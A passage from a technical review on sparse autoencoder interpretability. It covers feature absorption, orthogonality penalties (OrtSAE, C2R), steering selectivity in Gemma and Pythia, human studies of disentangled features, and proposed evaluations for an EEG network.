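Sparsity penalties cause some of these overlaps. Suppose a model represents "starts with E" along (1, 0) and the rest of the meaning of "elephant" along (0, 1), so the word "elephant" has the activations (1, 1). With one feature for each direction, both features have to be active, and their L1 norm is 2. If the autoencoder instead learns an "elephant" feature along (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone can represent the word with a value of 1.41. This lowers the L1 penalty, and under top-k it uses one feature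 instead of two.

The result is feature absorption, in which the "starts with E" feature responds to other words beginning with E but not to "elephant", an exception that is hard to guess from its label. The new feature also has a cosine of 0.71 with the "starts with E" feature, which it replaces for "elephant". Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C2R* that, for a simplified pair of features, L1 and top-k both favor this arrangement over two perpendicular features.

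Researchers distinguish absorption from two related problems. In feature splitting, a broad concept such as mathematics breaks up into narrower features for algebra, geometry and so on. In feature composition, concepts that can occur separately, such as "red" and "square", merge into a single "red square" feature.

### Steering four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether separated features also give separate control. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 sentences for training autoencoders and another 1,007 for testing. Each sentence had labels for four concepts:

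- Voice is active or passive.
- Tense is present or past.
- Sentiment is positive, neutral or negative.
- Domain is news, science, fantasy or other.

The concepts varied independently in one version of the data. In others, the researchers made positive sentiment more common in science sentences, with correlations up to 1. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on activations from Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, keeping both models' weights fixed.

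Most of the autoencoders' features were sensitive to only one concept (high disentanglement), but each concept was spread over many features (low completeness). Adding more features to a linear probe usually stopped helping much after about ten. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering one feature might fail to change its own concept but wouldn't change the others much.

For each value of each concept, such as "past tense", they found the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in, so that this error couldn't cause any of the changes. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how much the log-odds of every value changed. The selectivity of a feature is

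selectivity = |change in its own value| / Σ |change in each value of the other concepts|

The table shows the average selectivity, with the best feature's score in brackets. The shift autoencoder learns from the difference in activations between the two sentences in each pair.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
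| L1 | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-k | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-k | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering moved the target in the right direction but also changed many other concepts. The sum in the formula covers seven to nine unrelated values, so a selectivity of 0.25 means that each moved about half as much as the target on average. For the top-k autoencoder on Pythia, with a selectivity of 0.84, each moved about 15% as much. Mueller and colleagues describe the best scores as high, but even at 1.29 the unrelated changes add up to 78% of the intended change.

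Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the main cause. In four of the six comparisons, selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1.

Choosing the wrong feature could be another cause, because a feature that detects a concept in the input may not control it in the output. The researchers therefore repeated the test with features chosen by their estimated effect on the last-layer probes. These features generally produced much larger changes, but with slightly lower selectivity.

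The strength of the intervention may have contributed. Five times the highest activation is far outside a feature's normal range, and later layers may respond unusually to it. All the selectivity scores were measured at this strength, so they don't show how well a weaker intervention would work.

### Effects that add up but still spread

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times their highest activations. They predicted the joint effect by adding the effects of steering each feature separately. These predictions closely matched the measured effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder in the table. They call such features disjoint, meaning neither changes how the other works.

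Features can be disjoint without being selective. Suppose a "positive" feature lies along (1, 0) and a "science" feature along (0, 1), and the later layers convert them into these changes in log-odds:

| Change to the features | Positive sentiment | Science domain |
|---|---|---|
| Raise "positive" by 1 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| Raise "science" by 1 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Raise both by 1 | +2.5 | +3.8 |

The effects add up exactly, and the two dictionary vectors are perpendicular. But raising "positive" still makes the text more scientific, because the later layers use the "positive" direction for both concepts. If this intervention changed eight unrelated values by 0.8 each, its selectivity would be 2/6.4, or 0.31, about the same as for the L1 autoencoders.

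If raising both features changed positive sentiment by 4 instead of 2.5, the features would interact, meaning that the effect of one would depend on the other. An R² near 1 rules out large interactions but not small ones, because the wide range of strengths produces a lot of variation that adding the two effects can explain.

Disjoint features are still useful because a researcher who has measured each feature's side effects can predict what a combination will do, and perhaps cancel an unwanted effect with a second edit. In the example, lowering "science" by 0.27 while raising "positive" by 1 would leave the science log-odds almost unchanged.

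### Swapping names in arithmetic problems

The autoencoders in that experiment had no orthogonality penalty. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf tested the effect of adding one. Their procedure had three steps:

1. They took a top-k autoencoder with 65,536 features, 20 of them active per token, and trained it further on math problems with the penalty λ Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)².
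2. They froze the dictionary and inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of Gemma's 26 layers, so that everything the later layers received had to pass through it.
3. They trained small updates to the rest of the model so that it could work with the autoencoder.

They compared penalty weights λ of 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. A full dictionary has about 2.1 billion pairs of vectors, so each training step penalized only the pairs among 1,024 randomly chosen vectors. Because the model adapts to the dictionary, the experiment tests how to build a model that is easier to edit. It doesn't show whether the original Gemma's features are close to perpendicular.

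A theorem explains why overlap should make edits less precise. Suppose the model reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's dictionary vector. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.6, raising one feature by 10 also raises the reading of the other by 6. The theorem compares the model's output probabilities after an edit with the output if only the chosen feature had changed. On average over the features,

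squared error ≤ ½ ‖A‖² (d − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²)

Here A converts features into output scores, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The dictionary vectors have length 1, and μ is the average squared cosine between two different ones. The size of the edit is δ. On each input, K randomly chosen features are active, and their values are independent with mean zero and variance σ².

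The theorem's bound falls as μ falls, but it can't get close to zero. By the Welch bound, (d − 1)μ is at least d/m − 1, which is 27.4 for Gemma's dictionary, compared with 28.4 for random vectors. The squared error cannot exceed 2, so the theorem's bound is uninformative unless ‖A‖ or the activations are small. A top-k autoencoder also discards weak readings, which the formula doesn't account for. The theorem therefore gives a reason to avoid strongly overlapping features, but it doesn't predict how much a penalty will help in practice.

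The researchers found 12 features that represent men's first names and chose 30 arithmetic word problems about men. Whenever the feature for the name in the problem became active, they set it to zero and added the feature for one of the other names at a strength of 200. Combining the 12 original names, 11 replacements for each, and 30 problems gave 3,960 cases.

The new name appeared in the model's answer 62.2% of the time without a penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty. The old name almost always disappeared under every setting. Neither arithmetic accuracy nor automatic interpretability scores differed significantly between penalty weights.

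For a problem about how many pages Mike writes in a year, one edit replaced "Mike" with a feature for aquariums instead of another name. The edited model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer, 624.

### What the name swap measures

The edit achieved its intended effect more often (74.9%, up from 62.2%), but this does not mean it had fewer side effects. Miller and colleagues measured side effects using text overlap and feature change. Text overlap is the share of the unedited answer that reappears in the same order in the edited one, so higher is better. Feature change is how much the mix of active features differs between the two answers, so lower is better.

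| Penalty weight | Text overlap | Feature change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty was slightly better than none on both measures, though the confidence intervals for text overlap share some values (0.756 to 0.771 without a penalty, 0.766 to 0.779 with it). The two weaker penalties were worse than none, though the researchers acknowledge that these give no clear result. The pattern is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that less overlap between features means fewer side effects.

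Results for other concepts were also uneven. When the researchers swapped animals, text overlap rose from 0.761 without a penalty to 0.819 with the strictest one, and arithmetic accuracy rose from 62.8% to 72.5%. The new animal appeared about equally often in both cases (90.6% and 93.4%). When they swapped locations, text overlap hardly changed, but feature change fell from 0.236 to 0.182. In a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties again made the new name appear more often.

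The 3,960 cases reuse the same 12 names and 30 problems, so they provide less information than 3,960 independent cases would. The comparison also seems to use one trained model per penalty weight, so the differences could be partly due to chance in training.

The strictest penalty also left the model using only about two thirds as many features as it did without a penalty, so the improvement might come partly from having fewer active features and not only from the angles between them. A penalty doesn't have to reduce the number of features used, since the encoder-decoder penalty in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* greatly reduced the number of unused ones.

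The most important limit, which Miller and colleagues also point out, is that the names don't affect the answers, since Mike and Aquaman write the same number of pages. Keeping the arithmetic intact is therefore a fairly easy test, and the model without a penalty also passed it. A harder test would change "twice a week" to "three times a week" and check that the model now answers 936, with everything else in the text unchanged.

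### A cheaper penalty

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, used an orthogonality penalty mainly to reduce absorption and composition. At each training step, they randomly divide the 65,536 dictionary vectors into eight blocks. For each vector, they find the highest cosine with any other vector in its block:

OrtSAE penalty = average over i of (highest cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) in the block)²

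This penalizes each vector's overlap with its nearest neighbor, whereas the penalty of Miller and colleagues sums its overlaps with all vectors in the sample. The blocks change at every step, so two overlapping vectors will eventually land in the same block. Because the block size is fixed, computation grows linearly with dictionary size rather than quadratically. Applying the penalty every fifth step lengthened training by 11% with eight blocks and by 4% with 64.

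The researchers compared OrtSAE with two autoencoders that have no orthogonality penalty. BatchTopK is otherwise the same as OrtSAE. The Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested parts of its dictionary to each reconstruct the activations alone, which encourages the smallest part to learn broad concepts. The table gives results for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with about 70 active features per token.

| Measure | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | Matryoshka |
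|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.843 | 0.836 | 0.811 |
| Cosine with nearest neighbor | 0.354 | 0.112 | 0.148 |
| Absorption | 0.220 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| Composition | 0.490 | 0.340 | 0.349 |
| Removing unwanted correlations | 0.308 | 0.322 | 0.385 |

Absorption fell by 57% compared with BatchTopK, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The reduction was 65% at layer 12 and 53% in Llama 3 8B. To measure composition, the researchers trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each dictionary vector from about four simpler ones. A high score means the features are easy to break down. For example, a BatchTopK feature for the word "Queen" could be described as a combination of an OrtSAE feature for "Queen" and another for royal titles.

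But less overlap doesn't always mean less absorption. OrtSAE's vectors are closer to perpendicular than Matryoshka's, yet its absorption score is six times as high. Nesting evidently helps with broad concepts in a way that pushing vectors apart does not.

Korznikov and colleagues also report that OrtSAE finds 9% more distinct features, but the 9% is the share of OrtSAE's features with no counterpart in BatchTopK, meaning that their cosine with every BatchTopK feature is below 0.2. By the same rule, 1.5% of BatchTopK's features have no counterpart in OrtSAE. A random direction would usually meet this criterion too, since its highest cosine with 65,536 other random directions in this space is only about 0.09. The result therefore shows that the dictionaries differ, but not that OrtSAE's additional features are meaningful.

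The last row of the table comes from an intervention in which researchers delete features to make a classifier ignore an irrelevant cue, such as gender when predicting profession. OrtSAE was slightly better than BatchTopK at this, and Matryoshka was better than both.

The RAVEL benchmark is closer to Mueller and colleagues' experiment. It tests whether an edit can change one attribute of something, such as a city's continent, without changing its other attributes. OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka scored about the same, so making the dictionary vectors closer to perpendicular didn't make the edits more selective on this test.

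### Follow-up work in 2026

The *C2R* study retrained OrtSAE for comparison, using the same model and layer as the original OrtSAE paper. Jin and colleagues argue that OrtSAE treats absorption only indirectly, because it acts on dictionary vectors, while absorption concerns which features activate. They also warn that pushing all similar vectors apart equally hard can drive rare or new features away from useful directions.

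C2R therefore takes activations into account. For each feature and its nearest neighbor, the penalty multiplies their squared cosine by the sum of their norms over the batch:

C2R penalty = average over i of cos² · (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

If one feature has a value of 1 on four inputs, its norm is 2. If two features with the same direction split those inputs evenly, each has a norm of 1.41, for a total of 2.83. The L1 penalty is 4 in both cases, so it can't discourage this splitting, but C2R can. The C2R penalty is zero when the dictionary vectors are perpendicular, so it doesn't affect unrelated features.

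C2R produced less absorption and splitting than OrtSAE, without losing reconstruction quality. It also did better on two tasks that involve deleting or altering features, including the removal of unwanted correlations. But on RAVEL, a test of selective control, it only matched BatchTopK. Two penalties on overlapping features have now reduced absorption without improving RAVEL results.

Other designs do not require every pair of features to be perpendicular. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalizes a feature only to the extent that a few simpler vectors can reconstruct it. The autoencoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) picks features one at a time and subtracts each from the activations before picking the next. Each new feature describes what the earlier ones left over, so broad and specific features can be nearly perpendicular while features at the same level overlap. This seems sensible for concepts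 such as "dog" and "cat", which have a lot in common, because making their features perpendicular could make the dictionary describe the model less accurately.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), who also developed OrtSAE, make a more basic criticism in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, while the top-k autoencoder recovered 43%.

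They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts random. In one version, each dictionary vector had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones. They scored only slightly lower on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on probes that use only a few features (0.69 against 0.72).

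A cosine of 0.8 with the starting point still leaves some room to learn, because the vector can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a perpendicular direction. Even so, the result weakens the evidence from RAVEL both for and against a benefit from orthogonality. If the benchmark can hardly distinguish trained features from partly random ones, it may also miss a real benefit. *HiPACE* (2026) raises a related concern that standard benchmarks score one prompt or one feature at a time, although absorption affects whole families of broad and specific concepts.

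### Two sources of side effects

The findings of Miller and Mueller are compatible because side effects can arise in two places. One is the overlap between dictionary vectors, and the other is the way later layers use each vector. In the example with sentiment and science, the vectors were perpendicular, and raising "positive" by 1 changed the science log-odds by 0.8. Now suppose the two vectors have a cosine of 0.6 and the model reads features by taking dot products. Raising "positive" by 1 then also raises the reading of "science" by 0.6:

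| Angle between the vectors | Positive sentiment | Science domain |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine 0.6 | 2.0 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 2.3 | 0.8 + 3.0 · 0.6 = 2.6 |
| Perpendicular | 2.0 | 0.8 |

When the vectors overlap, the edit changes science more than sentiment. Making the vectors perpendicular removes most of the side effect. An orthogonality penalty can't remove the remaining 0.8, because it comes from the later layers.

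The theorem of Miller and colleagues doesn't count the remaining 0.8 as an error. Their ideal edit changes one feature and includes any effects of that change in later layers, so perpendicular vectors bring the error to zero even when a feature affects many concepts. The selectivity score of Mueller and colleagues counts every effect on an unrelated concept, wherever it arises, so an edit with zero error under the theorem can still have poor selectivity.

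Mueller and colleagues suggest that training for orthogonality may not produce features with independent effects. The example shows how that could happen, but their experiment didn't test this, because it used no orthogonality penalty and they didn't report the angles between the features they steered. Some of the side effects they found might come from overlap between the feature vectors, which an orthogonality penalty could reduce.

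The name-swapping experiment, by contrast, varied the penalty but didn't measure effects on a set of labeled, unrelated concepts. A further experiment could steer the four concepts in autoencoders trained with and without an orthogonality penalty, using the same model and several random seeds. This would show how much the penalty can reduce steering's effects on unrelated concepts. Removing the remaining effects would require changing the later layers too, or training directly for selective effects.

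## Human judgments and automatic interpretability scores

Most of the evidence comes from probes, scores or researchers' own reading of examples. Few studies have asked people whether they understand separated features better. Those that have mostly used pictures and words, and they suggest that people understand features better when each one has its own axis. Labels and sparsity seem to help more than orthogonality does.

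### Reproducing a picture with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave people one slider for each feature of a network that generates pictures or curves. Moving a slider immediately changed the output, and people tried to match a target generated by the same network. Someone who knows what each slider controls, such as size or rotation, should finish quickly.

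Two of the datasets, dSprites (simple shapes) and Sinelines (curves made by adding a straight line to a sine wave), had five known factors each. For each of these datasets, 15 online participants tried an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a generator with one slider per true factor. The disentanglement score in the table is the one based on feature importance, described earlier.

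| Dataset | Network | Disentanglement | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

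The disentanglement score ranked the networks correctly on both datasets, but three networks per dataset provide limited evidence. The score did not reliably indicate difficulty. Both variational autoencoders scored 0.40, yet participants found one about as easy as the true factors and the other nearly as hard as the ordinary autoencoder. In a pilot study with three people who thought aloud, one participant was confused that two sliders of the dSprites network moved the shape diagonally. The network had mixed horizontal and vertical position, much like the rotated hand and grip features.

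Ross and colleagues then tested networks that draw handwritten digits, with 105 new participants, 15 per network. With five features, people matched 38% of targets using the ordinary autoencoder and 40% using the variational one. A penalty on statistical dependence between the features raised this to 62%. Adding digit labels, so that the digit had its own control, raised it to 73%.

The increase from 40% to 62% is the study's closest thing to a human test of a separation penalty. It is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence in a study with 435 statistical tests. The network with the penalty also reconstructed digits less accurately, which suggests that it could generate a narrower range of them. That might have let people hit more targets by luck, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge.

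Labels had a clearer effect on understanding. Average difficulty was 5.0 with the penalty alone and 3.4 with both the penalty and labels. Ten students also thought aloud while using three of the networks, and nine of them found the one with labels the easiest to understand. For the network with the penalty but no labels, the students gave features names like "3-5-6" and "6-7", so the digit was still mixed with the drawing style. With labels, several people independently described the same feature as rotation or skew.

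In another, more common kind of test, people looked at examples of a feature and guessed whether its value in a new example was low, medium or high. On Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. They could match examples by eye without working out what the feature meant. Looking at a feature's strongest examples can therefore give a misleading impression of how well people understand it.

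The slider task requires a decoder, which PTSM doesn't have. Even with one, 64 sliders would probably be too many. Ross and colleagues suspect that people can't understand a representation with 100 features unless they need to consider only a few at a time, which is a good argument for sparsity.

### Rotating the axes of a trained network

The diagonal sliders suggest that the choice of axes matters. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this on AlexNet, an early image network, after training it to recognize places. They used pictures labeled with nearly 1,200 concepts, such as objects, textures and colors. For each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then measured how much these regions overlapped with each concept, as a fraction of the total area covered by either. If the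 fraction exceeded 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept.

Randomly rotating a layer's 256 axes reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, but accuracy stayed exactly the same because the next layer can undo the rotation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop in this number both for a network trained on places and for one trained on objects. The rotation ambiguity proved earlier can therefore make a network much less interpretable in practice, and a covariance penalty wouldn't prevent this.

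Bau and colleagues also checked their automatic labels with online raters. For last-layer units that the raters found interpretable, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer, which responds mostly to colors and textures, they accepted 37% and 82%. The detector count therefore approximates human judgment reasonably well in the last layer but poorly in the first.

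Adding batch normalization raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but substantially reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lets the network rotate the axes of its representations more easily during training. PTSM uses batch normalization in both branches, so it should be checked for the same effect, though a small EEG network may behave differently.

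### Putting a name on an axis

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) used labels to choose the rotation. The method replaces a batch normalization layer with one that whitens the features, then rotates them so that examples of each named concept have the highest possible average on that concept's axis. For example, pictures of airplanes determine one axis and pictures of beds another.

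The hand and grip features show why this works. On left-hand trials, the hand feature h averages 1, while the rotated feature (h + e)/√2 averages 0.71 because the strong and weak grips cancel out. Choosing the axis with the highest average therefore recovers h, whereas whitening alone would allow either feature. As before, a single label fixes only one axis of the task vector.

Concept whitening changed the accuracy of four image networks by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues also trained a network with concept labels but no whitening. In that network, features from pictures of different concepts had an average cosine of 0.74, about the same as in an ordinary network. With concept whitening, the average was 0.05. Whitening evidently did something the labels alone didn't, although centering and decorrelating the features would lower these cosines anyway. The article evaluates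 the axes with example pictures and ranking scores, not with a user study.

An axis named after a concept can still represent something else. When the researchers applied the method to the second layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or gray objects on a blue background, and a picture of a blue bed ranked higher on it than on the "bed" axis. In the sixteenth layer, the pictures that ranked highest on the "airplane" axis were all of airplanes.

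Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage between whitened axes. They defined the concepts "is 1", "is 2" and "is 3" for handwritten digits and gave the first two their own axes. They could still predict any of the three concepts from any of the axes they tested. Two reasons are that uncorrelated features can depend on each other, and that each axis in a convolutional layer produces a whole map of values, which the usual checks of purity reduce to a single number.

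In another experiment, without whitening, they trained a network to detect fours and fives using only pictures of other digits. A second network received just the two resulting probabilities and had to tell odd digits from even ones. Correct labels would not have helped, since every picture was neither a four nor a five, but the second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Small variations in the probabilities carried information about the other digits. A feature correctly named "left-hand imagery" could reveal who the person is in the same way.

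### Scores from a language model

Because human studies are slow, researchers often use a language model to judge features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure used in *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict which new texts activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

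The score depends on the mix of new texts. If only one in ten activates the feature, always predicting "inactive" is right 90% of the time. The examples used to write the description also matter. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) notes that its version of the method assumes the texts with the strongest activations represent a feature's core meaning. Suppose an EEG feature responds strongly to left-hand imagery and weakly to Anna's resting rhythm. A description based on the strongest trials would mention only the imagery, so the leak of subject information would go unnoticed.

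A high score also doesn't mean that a feature responds to every example of its concept. The score of the "starts with E" feature that misses "elephant" would drop only slightly, because few of the new texts would contain that word. SAEBench tests separately for absorption by measuring how much of a concept's representation other features carry in place of its main ones. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) infers from such results that autoencoders with very few active features have more absorption. A stronger sparsity penalty could therefore make features easier to describe but less reliable at detecting their concepts.

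*AbsTopK* (2025) leaves out the automatic score because other researchers have questioned its reliability. In the earlier experiment, partly random dictionaries scored nearly as well as ordinary ones, which supports this caution.

### Evaluations that vary the penalties

Some of the best human evidence for sparsity comes from older work on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Klindt and colleagues describe two experiments with a word intrusion test, in which people try to spot a word that doesn't belong among the top words for a feature. In one experiment, making the vectors sparse raised accuracy from 57% to 71%. In the other, people were right 92% of the time with sparse features and 46% with features from singular value decomposition, a method that produces perpendicular directions. Those sparse features were also nonnegative, which may explain part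 of the difference.

Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025), in *BrainExplore*, varied an L1 penalty on brain data. They used fMRI scans of eight people looking at photographs and broke the activity in each brain region down into patterns. AI models labeled the photographs with about 1,300 concepts. A pattern's score for a concept is the share of its most activating photographs that show the concept, with an adjustment for rare concepts. The researchers counted a concept as found if at least one pattern scored above 0.5 for it.

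The largest autoencoder's patterns matched 18.2% of the concepts without an L1 penalty, and 21.1%, 23.3% and 25.0% as the penalty increased. The number of patterns was the same each time, so the gain didn't come from having more chances to match a concept. The strongest penalty also matched the most concepts at the three smaller sizes. These figures come from the data used to choose the settings, so they may be somewhat too high.

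The study also compared principal component analysis (PCA), which produces perpendicular, uncorrelated patterns, with ICA, which looks for independent ones. The researchers trained both on real scans and on simulated scans that another model had predicted from photographs. When scored on real scans only, a single run of ICA found 10.4% of the concepts and PCA found 1.8%. Individual points in the brain, with no decomposition, gave 3.8%, though there were many more of them to choose from. When trained on only the real scans, ICA found slightly fewer concepts than PCA (0.9% against 1.5%, averaged over the eight people), so it apparently needs a lot of data.

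Orthogonality penalties have shown no comparable benefit. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* describes an ablation in which neither the orthogonality loss nor the L1 penalty seemed necessary for interpretability. The researchers judged this from examples they chose themselves, and the top-k rule kept the features sparse even without L1. In the name-swapping experiment, an orthogonality penalty also left automatic interpretability scores about the same.

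None of these evaluations involved people interpreting the features of a task branch and a subject branch, so they provide only indirect evidence about networks like PTSM.

### A fair test for EEG

For EEG, researchers could train PTSM with all its penalties, with each penalty removed in turn, and with none, using several random seeds for each version. They would then show experts a map of the electrodes, frequencies and moments associated with each feature, without saying which network it came from. They could include maps from networks trained on shuffled hand labels to measure how often experts find meaning in noise.

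The raters should not be the people who built the network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that 16 students were used, to reduce the influence of the authors' own judgments, and that they rated image features as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. Raters of EEG maps would need to know what a motor rhythm looks like. It would also be better to ask them to predict a feature's value on new trials, including trials where the feature is weak, because a convincing map can still be misleading.

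A map of a network's weights can mislead readers about which electrodes carry a signal. Suppose electrode A records the hand signal plus noise, and electrode B records only the same noise. Subtracting B from A isolates the hand signal, so the weight map would highlight B, although B contains no information about the hand. A map of each electrode's covariance with the feature would correctly leave B blank.

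Researchers should write down the expected physiology before seeing any maps. For example, a feature for left-hand imagery should track the weakening of the mu and beta rhythms over the right motor area after the cue. Subject features should match separate measurements, such as skull thickness from a brain scan, the frequency of the alpha peak, or the 1/f background that carried some of the identity information in two foundation models.

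Wasserman and colleagues similarly confirmed that a brain region known to respond to faces matched concepts related to people and faces. They also measured how much the concepts found in each region overlapped between pairs of people. The overlap ranged from 0.67 to 0.84 across nine regions, but it was significantly above a baseline with shuffled regions in only two. So even a high overlap can be weak evidence without a baseline.

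The features should also reappear when the network is retrained. *Superposition Without Interference?* cites earlier work in which sparse autoencoders often learned substantially different features from the same data when only the random seed changed. For PTSM, researchers could pair each task feature from one run with the most strongly correlated feature from another. This comparison needs a baseline too, because with 64 unrelated features and 100 independent trials, the best match would by chance have an absolute correlation of about 0.26.

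Even a stable feature that experts can name may not come from the motor cortex. If people glance toward the side of the cued hand, their eye movements could produce a feature that predicts the hand and reappears in every training run. Comparing the feature with known physiology could reveal this, because eye signals are strongest at the front of the head rather than over the motor areas.
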